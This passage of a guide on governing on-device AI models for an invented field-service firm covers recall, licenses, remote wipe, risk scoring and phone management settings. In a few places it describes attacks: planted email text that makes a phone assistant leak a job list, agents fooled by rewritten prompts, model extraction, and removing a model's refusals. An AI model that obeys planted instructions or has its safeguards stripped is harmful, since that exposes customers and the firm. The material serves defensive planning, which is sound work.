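An attacker could also exploit rollback. The firm's signature on release 14 remains valid after the recall, so the attacker could put the withdrawn model back on a phone and the app would accept it. To prevent this, the signed manifest should include a release number, and the app should reject any number lower than the highest it has accepted.

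### Stopping phones that still connect

A server can refuse any app below a minimum version, which gives people a strong reason to update. Many games on Sony's PlayStation 4 require the latest version for online play, and Rula and colleagues found that 65% of the console's applications reached 90% adoption within a day. This is partly because the console, by default, downloads updates when nobody is using it.

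With the check, a phone only has to connect for the recall to work and doesn't have to install anything. If 90% of the phones that ever reconnect do so on any given day, the recall has yet to reach about 1,270 phones after one day and 310 after three. When the firm relies on updates at p = 0.25, 4,392 phones remain after three days.

However, refusing a login blocks only what the server provides. The model on the phone can keep answering questions unless the developers designed the app to stop it after a refusal. People may also stay logged in for weeks, so the app should check its version every time it connects.

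Remote disablement stops a withdrawn model more directly. The app looks for a short signed message that lists withdrawn releases, and stops the model if its own release is on the list. This doesn't require an app store's approval or a tap from the technician. The app should switch off only the model, so that the manuals and the fixed steps for shutting off the power stay available.

A switch that can disable the model on 10,000 phones is also a target for attackers. An attacker who took over the duty officer's account could disable the model during a busy week or falsely announce that a recall was over. The firm could let one person stop the model but require two people to restart it, because mistakenly stopping it is usually much less dangerous than mistakenly restarting it.

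The firm has no such switch inside Apple's or Google's models. It can turn off the features the vendor lets administrators control, but otherwise has to wait for the vendor. NCC Group gives the example of a company whose browser has a newly discovered flaw. The company can contain the problem if it can move to another browser for a few days, but dependence on one vendor may delay the move. If the firm's staff rely on a built-in assistant to summarize work orders, the firm should choose a substitute before it needs one.

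### Expiry dates and offline work

The app can stop the model on an offline phone only if it received the instruction in advance. Each time the app connects, the server could issue a signed license that lets the model run for the next 72 hours. When the firm withdraws release 14, the server stops renewing licenses for that release. Every unmodified copy of the app then stops the model within three days, as the leaders require, even if the phone never reconnects.

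An expiring key is a stronger version of the same idea. The app deletes the key to the encrypted model when the license expires, so someone who later finds the phone has only an unreadable file. In either version, the app should keep a record of the latest time the clock has shown, or a user could extend the license by setting the phone's clock back. Because a thief who can modify the app can remove the check, expiry protects technicians from outdated advice much better than it protects the model from theft.

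A technician can use the model without a connection only until the license expires. With a three-day license, someone who spends five days at a remote mine will lose access after the third day. A longer license would prevent this, but it would also let a withdrawn model give dangerous advice for longer, up to a week with a seven-day license.

The firm can at least compare the harm from interrupting technicians with the harm from leaving a faulty model in use. If 1% of technicians go more than three days without connecting in a typical week, and 0.1% go more than seven, a three-day license would cause about 5,200 interruptions a year and a seven-day license about 520. The firm, meanwhile, may withdraw a model only once every two years. The shorter license is a tolerable nuisance if interrupted technicians open a paper manual, but if they are likely to guess instead, the interruptions could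 cause more injuries than the faulty model.

Some measures make a short license easier to live with:

- The app can warn technicians to renew the license before they leave for a remote site.
- A dispatcher can read out a renewal code over an ordinary telephone.
- Advice that could injure someone can expire after three days, while harmless functions such as summarizing notes continue for a month.
- A technician with a long remote assignment can get a longer license, which the firm records as an exception.

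Howell and colleagues warn that sending updates to people who are offline for long periods may be almost infeasible, and advise administrators to prepare for these users in advance. If stopping the model would endanger someone, as it might in a medical monitor, the device should switch to simpler fixed rules instead of shutting down.

Managers might set a stricter tolerance, requiring 99% of phones to stop running the model within 24 hours. The 72-hour license doesn't guarantee this. Because only 90% of phones connect daily, more than 1,000 could still be running the model after the first day, although some of their licenses would expire sooner. The managers would have to shorten the license to a day or relax the tolerance.

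### Lost, stolen and retired devices

If a phone is stolen, the firm's main concern is the data on it. A full wipe, which deletes everything the user has stored, suits a company phone. For an employee's own phone, the firm can use an enterprise wipe, which deletes only the settings, data and apps that the employer installed. Howell and colleagues also describe management systems that control individual work apps without enrolling the phone. The firm could use one to erase its app's data from the phones of technicians who refuse to enroll, and might then be able to give them the version that stores customer records.

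Howell and colleagues call remote wipe "a fundamentally unreliable security control" when used alone. The wipe functions built into iPhones and Android phones need power and a network connection, so a thief can block them by switching the phone off. A thief may also read the data before the wipe command arrives. Some management products can wipe a phone that is offline. An administrator can also set a phone to wipe itself after too many wrong passcodes or after a set time without contact. The time limit creates the same conflict as an expiring license, and a technician returning from the mine could also lose a week of unsent notes.

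The firm can revoke the phone's credentials without reaching the phone, because the server is what rejects them. The firm should do this as soon as someone reports a loss, and then try to wipe the phone.

When the firm retires a device, it can use cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data unreadable. A key is typically a few dozen bytes long, so the device can destroy it almost instantly, while overwriting a large model takes longer and may miss copies elsewhere in storage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends cryptographic erasure where the hardware supports it, and recommends checking that it worked and keeping a written record. For highly sensitive material, it recommends physically destroying the storage.

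The method fails if another copy of the key exists. If all 10,000 phones use the same key for the model, destroying the key on one phone achieves little, because a thief can get it from another. The Canadian Centre therefore advises encrypting the model separately for each device where feasible. It also advises organizations to ask for secure erasure when they buy equipment. If the firm waits to ask until a contractor is removing its 500 cameras, it may be too late.

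### Machines that act before anyone can intervene

A remote stop may be fast enough for an app that gives bad advice, but not for a machine. A vehicle traveling at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters a second. If a remote supervisor needs two seconds to notice a problem and react, the vehicle travels 28 meters before it begins to brake, and a slow connection adds to that distance.

The Canadian Centre recommends finding every point where AI interacts with physical equipment, working out the worst result of a failure there, and adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI. For the depot gate controlled by a camera, the emergency button and the pressure strip should cut the motor's power through their own circuit. If they only send a signal to the program that runs the model, a fault in that program could also keep them from stopping the gate.

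Cutting the power is not always safe. A vehicle on a road needs a separate system that can brake while keeping control of the steering, and a crane needs a brake that grips when the power fails so that it doesn't drop its load. A spring-return valve, one of the Canadian Centre's examples, moves to a preset position if it loses power. Engineers have to choose the right position, since a fuel valve should usually close but a cooling valve may need to open.

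Simple limits on the device can also act faster than a person. For example, the gate's controller could switch to manual operation if the camera triggers more than 20 movements in ten minutes. The Canadian Centre advises ensuring that such protections still work when cloud security services are unavailable.

After an emergency stop, someone has to do the AI's work by hand. At the depot, a guard needs a key, a button on the gate and enough practice to use them safely. One guard may be able to cover for one failed camera, but if the firm withdraws the vehicle detector from 30 gates on the same morning, it needs 30 guards at once or has to decide which gates will stay closed. To find out whether guards can run the gates by hand, the firm can switch the AI off at one depot for a day, which also tests the emergency stop.

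### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these controls can recall weights that someone has taken out of the app. A thief's own software doesn't check for a license or a stop message, and the thief can make any number of copies. Openly released weights can't be recalled either. A publisher can take down the download page, but people who already have the file can keep using and sharing it.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model's safeguards, for example by retraining it to answer questions it used to refuse. Kadadekar's tests showed that compression alone can sharply reduce a small model's refusals, so the firm should assume that a determined holder of the weights can remove most refusals.

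After a theft, the firm can still limit the damage. It can revoke the copied app's credentials so that the app can't download work orders, and change any alarm codes the model may have memorized. It can also replace the model on technicians' phones, so that the stolen one gradually goes out of date and attacks developed on it are less likely to work on those phones.

One argument is that this matters little for models small enough to fit on a phone. Apple advises developers not to use its on-device model for logical reasoning. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can download a larger public one and modify it, so stealing the firm's repair model would let them do almost nothing new.

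Small models keep improving. The iPhone 17 Pro has a much larger built-in model than the iPhone 16, and agents small enough to run on a phone can now operate other apps, though still unreliably. A company that concluded two years ago that phone models could only summarize and suggest replies would need to revisit that conclusion.

Neither side's evidence measures how much harm people could do with a stolen phone model. The first argument is still stronger for copies the firm has already shipped, because a stolen file doesn't become more capable by itself. Its holder can retrain it or connect it to other software, but could usually do the same with a newer public model. Progress matters more for the firm's next release, which may be able to do things the last one couldn't.

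Size is also a poor guide to the harm a specialized model can do. A tiny model that predicts the firm's bids could cost it more than a large one that explains boiler faults. Before each release, the firm should therefore test what the model can do with its refusals removed, and ask whether its leaders would accept strangers having that version permanently.

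## Scoring and comparing the risks

Before the firm's leaders decide whether to accept the risk of someone stealing the model, they need to know roughly how likely a theft is, what it would cost, and whether the money for preventing it would be better spent on other risks. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) multiply likelihood by impact and call the result the exposure. For mobile AI, the likelihood is hard to estimate credibly because most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

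### How practical the attacks are

The firm can start from Huang and colleagues' judgment that copying a model file is often practical, while controlling another person's inputs or watching the model run on that person's phone is harder.

Even an attack that reaches other people's phones may fail on some of them. For example, someone can tamper with training so that the model drains the battery without becoming less accurate. The tampered model produces fewer zeros, which some chips skip to save time and power. On a chip that doesn't skip zeros, the attack may have no effect.

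The survey by Huang and colleagues rates control of inputs as less practical. That judgment fits the research they reviewed, which is mostly about image models, but it doesn't fit an assistant that reads email, because anyone who knows a technician's address can supply the input. The firm should therefore treat attacks that use planted text as easy to attempt.

### Why a success rate is not a yearly frequency

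A laboratory success rate shows how often an attack works once someone tries it. A register also needs the chance that someone will try:

yearly chance of harm = chance of an attempt in the year × chance that the attempt succeeds

In an example from Quinn and colleagues, a health organization believes there is a 70% chance that a criminal group will target it and a 30% chance that the attack would succeed. The chance of a loss is therefore 21%. The loss would be $1.3 million to $2.5 million, so the exposure is between $273,000 and $525,000.

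Rewritten attack texts fooled the strongest phone agent in Jin and colleagues' tests about 85% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that a burglar tries this once against the hypothetical firm next year, the chance of harm is 8.5%. If burglars make four independent attempts, it is over 99.9%. The risk therefore also depends on how often burglars try, which laboratory tests can't measure. Police reports, insurers' claims data and the firm's own count of suspicious work orders are better guides to that number.

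The success rate may not carry over either. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried the memory-reading tool that Sun and colleagues had used to extract models from 66% of protected apps. They recovered no complete, usable copy of any of the ten encrypted models they tested. Some apps resisted the tool, while others wouldn't run their model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. Ten attempts are too few to show that the tool no longer works, since a tool with a 25% success rate would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

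Unencrypted models are easy to copy. Nayan and colleagues collected about 16,500 models from Android apps and could copy 48.81% of them just by unpacking the app. If the firm left its model unencrypted, it should assume that any competent attempt to copy it would succeed, and estimate only how many people would try.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues describe a wider gap of this kind in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Researchers often study a model in isolation, but in practice it is part of a larger system.

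### Losses per phone and losses for the whole fleet

Some losses happen phone by phone. Suppose each of the firm's 10,000 phones has a 0.5% chance per year of a customer data loss that costs $4,000. The expected loss is:

10,000 × 0.005 × $4,000 = $200,000 a year

A copied model is different because every phone holds the same one. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance per year that the holder of any given phone copies the model, and that the first copy to reach a competitor costs the firm $1.5 million, mostly in lost contracts. A second copy adds nothing. The firm avoids the loss only if nobody copies the model from any of the 10,000 phones, so the chance of a loss is:

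1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

The expected loss is about $948,000 in the first year, although the chance per phone is only one-fiftieth of the chance of a data loss. Over two years, the chance that someone copies the model at least once rises to 86%. The expected loss rises to about $1.3 million, rather than doubling to $1.9 million, because the firm can lose the model's secrecy only once. The firm would face a new risk of loss if it introduced a substantially new model.

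The difference also affects which treatments work best.

| Treatment | Customer data, per year | Copied model, first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $948,000 |
| Halve the chance per phone | $100,000 | $590,000 |
| Remove the app from the 3,000 personal phones | $140,000 | $755,000 |
| Halve the cost of a loss | $100,000 | $474,000 |

Halving the chance per phone halves the expected data loss but cuts the expected loss from model copying by only 38%. The saving on copying is still larger in dollars, at about $358,000 compared with $100,000 for data loss. But protecting each phone does less to reduce the copying risk as the fleet grows. With 50,000 phones, halving the chance would reduce the expected loss from copying by less than 8%, because someone would probably copy the model anyway. Reducing the loss a copy would cause, for example by shipping a less valuable model, lowers the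 expected loss by the same percentage for a fleet of any size.

### Testing the independence assumption

The 63% figure assumes that copying on one phone doesn't make copying on another more likely, which is doubtful because someone might publish a tool that makes copying easy for everyone. Suppose a tool appears in one year out of ten and raises the chance per phone to 0.055%, while in other years the chance is 0.005%. The long-run average per phone is still 0.01%, but the average yearly chance of losing the model falls to 45% and the expected loss to about $681,000. If people copied the model only in years when a tool was available, with a 0.1% chance per phone, these figures would fall to 10% and $150,000. The risk of copying would then rank below the risk to customer data.

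The expected loss falls because copying is concentrated in a few years, and extra copies in those years do no further harm. Assuming independence is therefore pessimistic for the model, as long as the average chance per phone is right.

It is optimistic to assume that phones lose customer data independently of each other. If a firm has 10,000 phones, each with a 0.5% chance of losing data in a year at a cost of $4,000, then under that assumption about 50 phones lose data each year, and the total cost is between roughly $144,000 and $256,000 in 95% of years. If the risk comes instead from one flaw that would expose all the phones at once, the average is still $200,000 a year, but the firm would lose nothing in most years and $40 million in about one year out of 200. A company that could easily afford $200,000 every year might not survive a $40 million loss, so the risk register should also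 record the worst plausible loss from a single cause.

### Replacing each number with a range

Every input so far is a single guess. Quinn and colleagues note that some specialists consider a range more useful and probably more accurate. They suggest checking whether a range is wide enough by asking the estimator if they would bet $100 that the true value lies inside it. The firm's ranges might look like this.

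| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a data loss, per phone | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Cost of each data loss | $2,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly chance of copying, per phone | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Cost of a copied model | $200,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |

The expected data loss is now between $40,000 and $1 million a year, and the expected loss from copying is between $19,000 and about $2.9 million. The ranges overlap, so the ranking is no longer certain.

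The four inputs have 81 possible combinations, and copying is the larger risk in 50 of them. Counting the combinations equally assumes that extreme values are as likely as middle ones. Quinn and colleagues describe a common formula that gives the middle estimate four times the weight of either extreme. With those weights, copying ranks first 77% of the time. A Monte Carlo simulation also covers values between the three estimates by drawing thousands of random values from the ranges.

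Copying is therefore probably the larger financial risk, but the firm shouldn't commit a large budget on that basis yet. The ranking depends most on the cost of a copied model. Copying ranks first in 6 of 27 combinations if that cost is $200,000, the amount the firm spent on fine-tuning, and in 24 of 27 if it is $3 million. With the other inputs at their middle values, the ranking changes at about $316,000. The sales team can probably judge whether a competitor with the model would win more than $316,000 of the firm's business, and asking them is cheaper than further research on attack rates.

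### The five-by-five color matrix

Many companies skip this arithmetic and place each risk on a matrix with five levels of likelihood, five levels of impact, and colors from green to red. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* defends matrices because assessors don't have to understand the underlying mathematics or spend hours debating a precise number. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* says matrices also give an assessment structure and make it easy for others to see what the assessors did, but it cites a study in which people rated the same hazards very differently.

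*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of risk matrices. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the matrix's rankings can be worse than random.

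For example, suppose the invented firm uses the likelihood levels of the UK's National Risk Register, as given in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021): under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and over 25%. Its first four impact levels have upper limits of $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, and the fifth covers anything higher. The firm scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood level number by its impact level number.

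| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied model | 5 × 4 | 20 | $948,000 |
| Copied model, chance per phone halved | 5 × 4 | 20 | $590,000 |
| Camera outage: 0.3% chance of a $1.2 million loss | 2 × 4 | 8 | $3,600 |
| Customer data, scored per incident | 5 × 1 | 5 | $200,000 |
| Customer data, scored per year | 5 × 3 | 15 | $200,000 |

The matrix shows no benefit from a treatment that saves $358,000. It also ranks a $3,600 risk above a $200,000 one, unless the team scores a whole year's data losses together.

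*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a similar error with fuel leaks. A one-ounce leak five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, but a matrix from a US military standard would rate it below a ten-pound leak once a week. Krisper objects to multiplying the levels at all, because "4" is a category label and doesn't mean twice as much as "2". Krisper would replace matrices with ranges, simulations and a loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of losing more than each amount.

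Risk matrices may do less harm in practice than these examples suggest. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's argument on data about infections from blood transfusions, where the more serious infections were rarer. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. However, the matrix's colors ranked the real infections correctly, and they found a wrong ranking only after adding artificial data points. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

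People also misread matrices. In two experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues found that a matrix was not always easier to understand than a short text. Numbering the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped, because it showed how quickly the real values increase. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the experiments, reports that members of the public got only 7 of 18 comparisons right with one common design. Colors biased people toward treatments that move a risk into a different color, and highly numerate people were the most susceptible.

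Calculated losses take longer to produce, and "$948,000" looks much more precise than the 0.01% guess it is based on. Quinn and colleagues warn that without supporting data, even well-intentioned analysis is little more than a guess. But a matrix needs the same guesses and reduces them to a color, whereas a range shows how uncertain they are. The firm should calculate ranges for the few risks competing for substantial funding. It can sort the minor ones with a matrix whose axes show actual percentages and dollar amounts.

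### Safety harms

Neither method should convert a technician's death into dollars and rank it against lost contracts. Krisper criticizes a widely used engineering method that rates everything from annoyances to safety failures on one severity scale. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on how hard it is to compare different kinds of consequence in a matrix.

Counting injuries is more useful. Suppose 10,000 technicians each ask the app 20 questions a day, 250 days a year. The app then gives 50 million answers a year. If one answer in a million causes a serious injury, that is 50 serious injuries a year. If the firm put a price on each injury, a large enough profit from the app could appear to justify all 50.

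The firm should set safety limits, such as its leaders' three-day limit on withdrawn models, and treat any risk that breaches them before it ranks the financial risks. Its budget is finite, so it will still have to choose between safety measures, which it can do by comparing how many injuries each would prevent for the same money.

### The completed register

The register lists the safety risks first, then the financial risks in order of expected loss. The dollar figures use the middle estimates, with ranges in brackets, and assume that treatment halves each phone's chance of data loss and of copying. For the assistant, the firm assumes a leaked job list would cost $300,000, so at an 8.5% yearly chance, the expected yearly loss is $25,500 before treatment.

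The leaders accepted the copying risk before anyone had estimated its cost. The head of product should show them the $590,000 figure and ask whether they still accept it.

| Cause | Event | Consequence | Owner | Treatment | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty model passes the release tests | A technician follows wrong advice about live wiring | Electrocution | Head of field operations | Reduce: fixed power-off steps, 72-hour license | Not priced; injury possible until someone finds the fault and for up to three days after withdrawal |
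| A camera misses a pedestrian | A heavy gate closes on the person | Crushing injury | Depot manager | Reduce: pressure strip that cuts the motor's power | Not priced; injury possible if the camera and the strip both fail |
| Someone copies the model from a phone | A competitor uses the copy | Lost contracts | Head of product | Accept, with inexpensive encryption | 39% chance and $590,000 in the first year ($10,000 to $2.3 million) |
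| Someone steals a phone that holds customer data | The thief reads the records | Compensation and investigation costs | Privacy officer | Reduce: keep the data only on phones the firm can erase | $100,000 a year ($20,000 to $500,000); far more if one flaw exposes every phone |
| A burglar plants text in an email | The phone's assistant sends out the job list | Burglary of an empty building | Head of mobile management | Avoid: block the assistant from work apps | Assumed 1% chance a year that the block fails and the list leaks; $3,000 a year |

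## Restricting AI features on managed and personal devices

The last treatment in the register works only if the firm can block a phone's assistant from work apps. That depends on who made the phone, who owns it and how the firm enrolled it.

| Phone | What the firm can control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised company iPhone | Most AI features one by one, Siri AI, and outside services such as ChatGPT | No general on-device-only setting |
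| Personal iPhone, enrolled | Movement of work data between apps; the ChatGPT connection, for now | Most of Apple's own AI features |
| Fully managed Android phone | AI apps, the built-in model, screen reading and agents | The phone maker's own AI needs separate settings |
| Company Android phone with a work profile | Most of these inside the work profile; agents on both sides | Much of the personal side |
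| Personal Android phone with a work profile | Most of these inside the work profile | An assistant on the personal side may read work screens |
| Personal phone, not enrolled | The firm's own app | Everything else |

### Apple's feature-by-feature controls

Administrators can't turn off all of Apple Intelligence, Apple's built-in AI features, with a single setting, so they have to block Writing Tools, image generation, email summaries and other features separately. Ladchartabi explains in *Apple Intelligence MDM Restrictions* that these restrictions work only on supervised devices. A company iPhone becomes supervised when it enrolls through Apple's business service, or when staff prepare it with a tool that erases it first. An unsupervised iPhone ignores the restrictions without reporting an error, so an administrator may believe they are working.

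A setting may also do less than its name suggests. According to Apple's *Device management restrictions for iPhone and iPad devices*, turning off Mail summaries stops users from requesting summaries but doesn't affect those that Mail generates automatically.

Apple moved these controls to declarative management in version 26.4 of its operating systems. The server sends the phone its required settings, and the phone applies them and reports changes on its own. Phones with earlier versions still need the old restrictions. Addigy's *How To Block all Apple Intelligence Settings via Declarative Management and MDM* covers five groups of newer settings: Apple Intelligence, external services, the keyboard, Siri and Math Notes. An administrator who fills in only the first group leaves the ChatGPT connection unchanged.

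Relution's *External Intelligence Settings* describes three options for external services. The firm can block the services, forbid users from signing in, or allow only accounts in one company workspace. If the firm forbids sign-in, technicians can still send requests to ChatGPT anonymously, whereas the workspace option requires them to sign in with a company account. The firm should set the workspace in only one place, because in Apple's older version of this control, if two policies name different workspaces, none is allowed.

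Many organizations would prefer to allow AI features that run on the phone and block the rest. In June 2026, an administrator asked on Apple's developer forum whether this was possible. An Apple product manager replied in *Apple Intelligence Management* that Apple doesn't provide a way to allow only on-device features. Administrators can instead turn off individual features that may use Private Cloud Compute or an outside service. The product manager also promised more controls for Siri AI and for Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what is in the camera's view.

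Apple has since added those controls. *SiriSettings* includes a switch for Siri AI, and Ladchartabi lists one for Visual Intelligence starting with the version 27 releases. But *IntelligenceSettings* has on-device-only options just for dictation and translation, and Ladchartabi's list has no general on-device-only option either, so the June answer still appears to hold.

If the firm accepts Private Cloud Compute but not ChatGPT, it can block external services and leave the rest on. If it can't accept any server processing, it has to block every feature that might use a server, including features that often run on the phone. Ladchartabi also found no control for Clean Up or natural language search in Photos, or for Siri's use of personal context. The Siri AI switch may cover personal context, but the firm should test that.

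### Android's separate routes to data

On Android, an administrator can disable AICore, the service that runs Gemini Nano. This stops features such as suggested replies and Recorder summaries from using the local model, but the Gemini app can still send questions to Google's servers. A firm that blocks only AICore may therefore leave users with only the less private, cloud-based option.

Google's *Gemini for work on Android* lists separate controls for the app, the website and the screen. An administrator can block the Gemini app and add its website to Chrome's blocklist. On Android 15, another setting prevents assistants and Circle to Search, a feature that looks up whatever the user circles, from reading the screen. On older versions, the administrator has to disable screenshots altogether, which would prevent the firm's technicians from capturing an error message for a colleague.

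An assistant may not need access to the screen, because App Functions, a framework introduced in Android 16, lets apps offer functions that other apps can call. Bayton's *12 deliveries of aemas* (2025) describes two controls, one over whether apps may offer functions and one over whether personal apps may call functions in work apps. Android 17 also lets authorized assistants use the framework to get data about the device. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says this won't return data from work profiles, and administrators can turn it off everywhere.

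Bayton reported in June 2026 that Google's standard management service had no setting for App Functions. Google's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for that service, now lists one. Cerberus' *Policies*, a guide to one MDM product, also lists the setting, which allows the functions by default. The firm should recheck its own console before assuming that a control is still unavailable.

The control for agents that operate other apps is easy to overlook because Google reused a setting called "nearby app streaming". The setting applies to fully managed phones and to the personal side of company phones with a work profile. Turning it off stops agents from tapping through apps, but App Functions and screen reading have separate controls. The firm has to block all three to prevent an assistant from accessing its job list.

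### Differences between phone makers

Samsung offers the on-device-only switch that Apple lacks. According to Samsung's *Data processing for Galaxy AI*, an administrator can force Samsung's AI features to process data on the phone, with separate settings for the work profile and the rest of the device. This matters because, as Samsung warns, data processed in the cloud may be used for model training.

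In the same console, selecting "All" in the list of individual features disables only the eight features on that list. Disabling every Galaxy AI feature requires a different setting, "Block all galaxy AI".

The AI features that users lose in on-device mode depend on the phone. Android Central's *Every Android flagship should steal this AI feature* reported in 2025 that the mode removed nearly all the best AI features from the Galaxy S24. The Galaxy S25 kept some or all functions of its call, writing, interpreting and note-taking tools, though it lost some summaries. Google offered no equivalent switch at that time. Samsung's setting covers only Samsung's features, so the firm still has to restrict Gemini separately on a Galaxy phone.

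These differences could affect which phones the firm buys next. If it wants technicians to have AI features without server processing, a recent Galaxy is easier to configure than an iPhone.

### The choices for personal phones

On a technician's own phone, the firm can protect the work app, keep work data in a separate area, or withhold the sensitive data.

App-level protection covers particular work apps, even on a phone the employee hasn't enrolled. Microsoft (2024) describes Intune settings that can block Writing Tools and Genmoji (custom emoji) inside protected apps and keep work data out of the phone's notification summaries. These settings work only in apps whose developers have added Microsoft's code, such as Outlook. Apple's own apps, including Notes, don't support them.

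If the technician enrolls the iPhone, the firm can also restrict how documents and copied text move from work apps to personal ones, even if the phone isn't supervised. The technician then couldn't paste a customer's email into a personal chatbot, but could still retype it or photograph the screen with another phone.

The older restriction also blocks the ChatGPT connection on unsupervised iPhones for now. Apple warns that it will stop working on those phones in a future release, so the firm shouldn't rely on it alone to protect the 3,000 personal phones. Owners can block many of the same features in Screen Time, Apple's parental and personal controls, but the firm can only ask them to do so.

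On Android, a work profile keeps agents out of work apps and excludes work data from App Functions. The Gemini app isn't available in the profile either, but technicians can open Gemini's website in a work browser unless the firm blocks the site.

The work profile boundary may not stop an assistant from reading the screen. In September 2026, an administrator reported in *AssistContentPolicy management type availability* (GMenzies, 2026) that assistants such as Gemini could capture screen content from a work profile. A Google community manager replied that the setting to prevent this should work on personal phones. But GMenzies said Microsoft insisted the setting wasn't available for those phones, and Microsoft's *Manage AI on Android with Intune* lists it only for company phones without a work profile.

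A firm that uses Intune should assume that a personal phone's assistant can read work screens until a test shows otherwise. The firm's developers can mark a screen as secure if it shows customer data, so that Android keeps it out of screenshots.

Technicians who refuse both enrollment and app-level protection should get the version of the app that saves nothing about customers. The firm could instead lend them company phones, which would cost $240,000 if 600 of the 3,000 technicians refuse and each phone costs $400. The firm might only need to lend phones to those who regularly work without a signal, since the others can look up customer records through the server.

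### A strict setting from the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department doesn't let its iPhones connect to ChatGPT because the feature lets department information leave the phone for processing in the cloud, according to STIGAView's *Apple iOS/iPadOS 26 must disable ChatGPT connection for Apple Intelligence*. Under the rule, administrators must block all such outside AI services, and failure to do so is a medium-severity violation.

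The invented firm could copy this rule with little disruption. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* states that the connection is off by default and asks for permission before sharing anything, so the block affects only people who would have turned the connection on.

The department goes further than most companies need to. It also blocks features such as Image Wand, which turns sketches into pictures, because it has not vetted Apple Intelligence and doesn't know the risk to sensitive information, but it rates this rule as low severity. For Samsung phones with Android 15, a rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024) allowed Galaxy AI on the device but prohibited AI apps that process device data in the cloud, including Gemini.

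STIGAView's *Apple iOS/iPadOS 26 must disable the use voice assistant (Siri)* makes an exception where the department needs Siri to meet accessibility law. Before turning off voice control or dictation, the firm should ask whether any technicians depend on them.

### Blocking everything

If the firm blocks every AI feature it can on its 7,000 company phones, along with chatbot apps and websites, it keeps most customer data away from the built-in assistants. It also stops attackers from using a planted email to make those assistants send out the job list, and it doesn't have to study each vendor's privacy terms. But a few Apple features remain, and the policy has little effect on the 3,000 personal phones. Technicians lose summaries and hands-free help, and the help desk has to explain why.

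If the firm blocks AI features, some technicians may move to tools it hasn't approved. The Center for Internet Security recommends disabling Apple Intelligence's connections to external AI services. According to its description of the impact, reproduced in Tenable's *2.9.1 Ensure External Intelligence Extensions Is Disabled*, users "would need to use separate third-party AI providers", but this is an expectation rather than a measurement. Surveys that find widespread unapproved use don't show whether blocking increases it, because they don't compare similar employees with and without a block.

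The firm can still work out how much displacement would make the block counterproductive. Suppose the 7,000 technicians would each give the approved assistant two customer emails a week, or 14,000 in total. Let s be the share of those requests that a block would push to unapproved chatbots, and r be how many times likelier a leak is there. Blocking reduces the expected number of leaks only if:

s × r < 1

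If an unapproved chatbot is ten times as likely as the assistant to leak an email, blocking the assistant causes more leaks than it prevents once more than 10% of requests, or 1,400 a week, move to the chatbot. If the chatbot is only twice as likely to leak, the block helps until half of the requests move. Neither the relative leak risk nor the share of requests that would move is known, but the firm could estimate the share by blocking the assistant in one region for a month and asking technicians anonymously what they used instead. This calculation covers only leaks. An assistant that can send messages creates other risks, which the block would still reduce.

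### Allowing AI by data class

A more selective policy allows AI for some kinds of data and not others. The invented firm might use three classes.

| Data | Permitted AI on company phones |
|---|---|
| Public manuals and fault codes | Built-in features, and ChatGPT through the company workspace |
| Staff schedules and internal notes | Built-in features, including Private Cloud Compute; no outside services |
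| Customer records, site photographs and alarm codes | The model in the firm's app only |

A phone can't reliably tell these classes of data apart, so the administrator has to set rules for each app that are strict enough for the most sensitive data it holds. Work email is the difficult case, because customers sometimes send alarm codes in it. Blocking summaries in Apple's Mail app wouldn't stop the automatic ones. The firm could move work email to Outlook, block Writing Tools there and exclude its messages from notification summaries.

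ChatGPT is harder to confine because Apple's setting allows or blocks the connection for the whole phone. A technician with access to the company workspace could use ChatGPT for a customer's email as easily as for a public manual. If the firm wouldn't tolerate that mistake, it should turn the connection off and provide a chatbot for manuals elsewhere.

This policy prevents the most serious leaks while leaving technicians an approved tool for ordinary work, which gives them less reason to look for another. It takes more effort to run because someone has to classify the data, assign rules to apps and revisit both when an app adds a feature. It also depends on technicians not copying customer data into the wrong place.

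### Allowing AI with monitoring

The firm could instead leave most features on, require work accounts, and review how technicians use those features. This prevents very little by itself, because a reviewer learns of a leaked alarm code only after the technician has sent it. But it shows the firm which tasks technicians want help with, and it may deter careless use.

A firm that wants to review AI requests would have incomplete records. AICore keeps no record of requests, and Apple's report of requests to Private Cloud Compute is stored on each phone. The example configuration in Apple's documentation turns that report off, so a firm that copies the configuration would lose the report too.

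Reviewing what remains would take about 12 hours a week if software flagged 1% of 14,000 weekly requests and a person spent five minutes on each flagged request. The saved requests would also be another store of customer data for the firm to protect.

The firm should allow AI on company phones according to the class of data involved, because its leaders have already ruled out leaving customer data where they can't erase it. Monitoring suits a trial with a hundred volunteers and invented customer records. It makes sense to block each new feature completely until someone has tested it, particularly as Apple now turns Apple Intelligence on by default when users set up or update a supported phone.

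### Checking that a setting works

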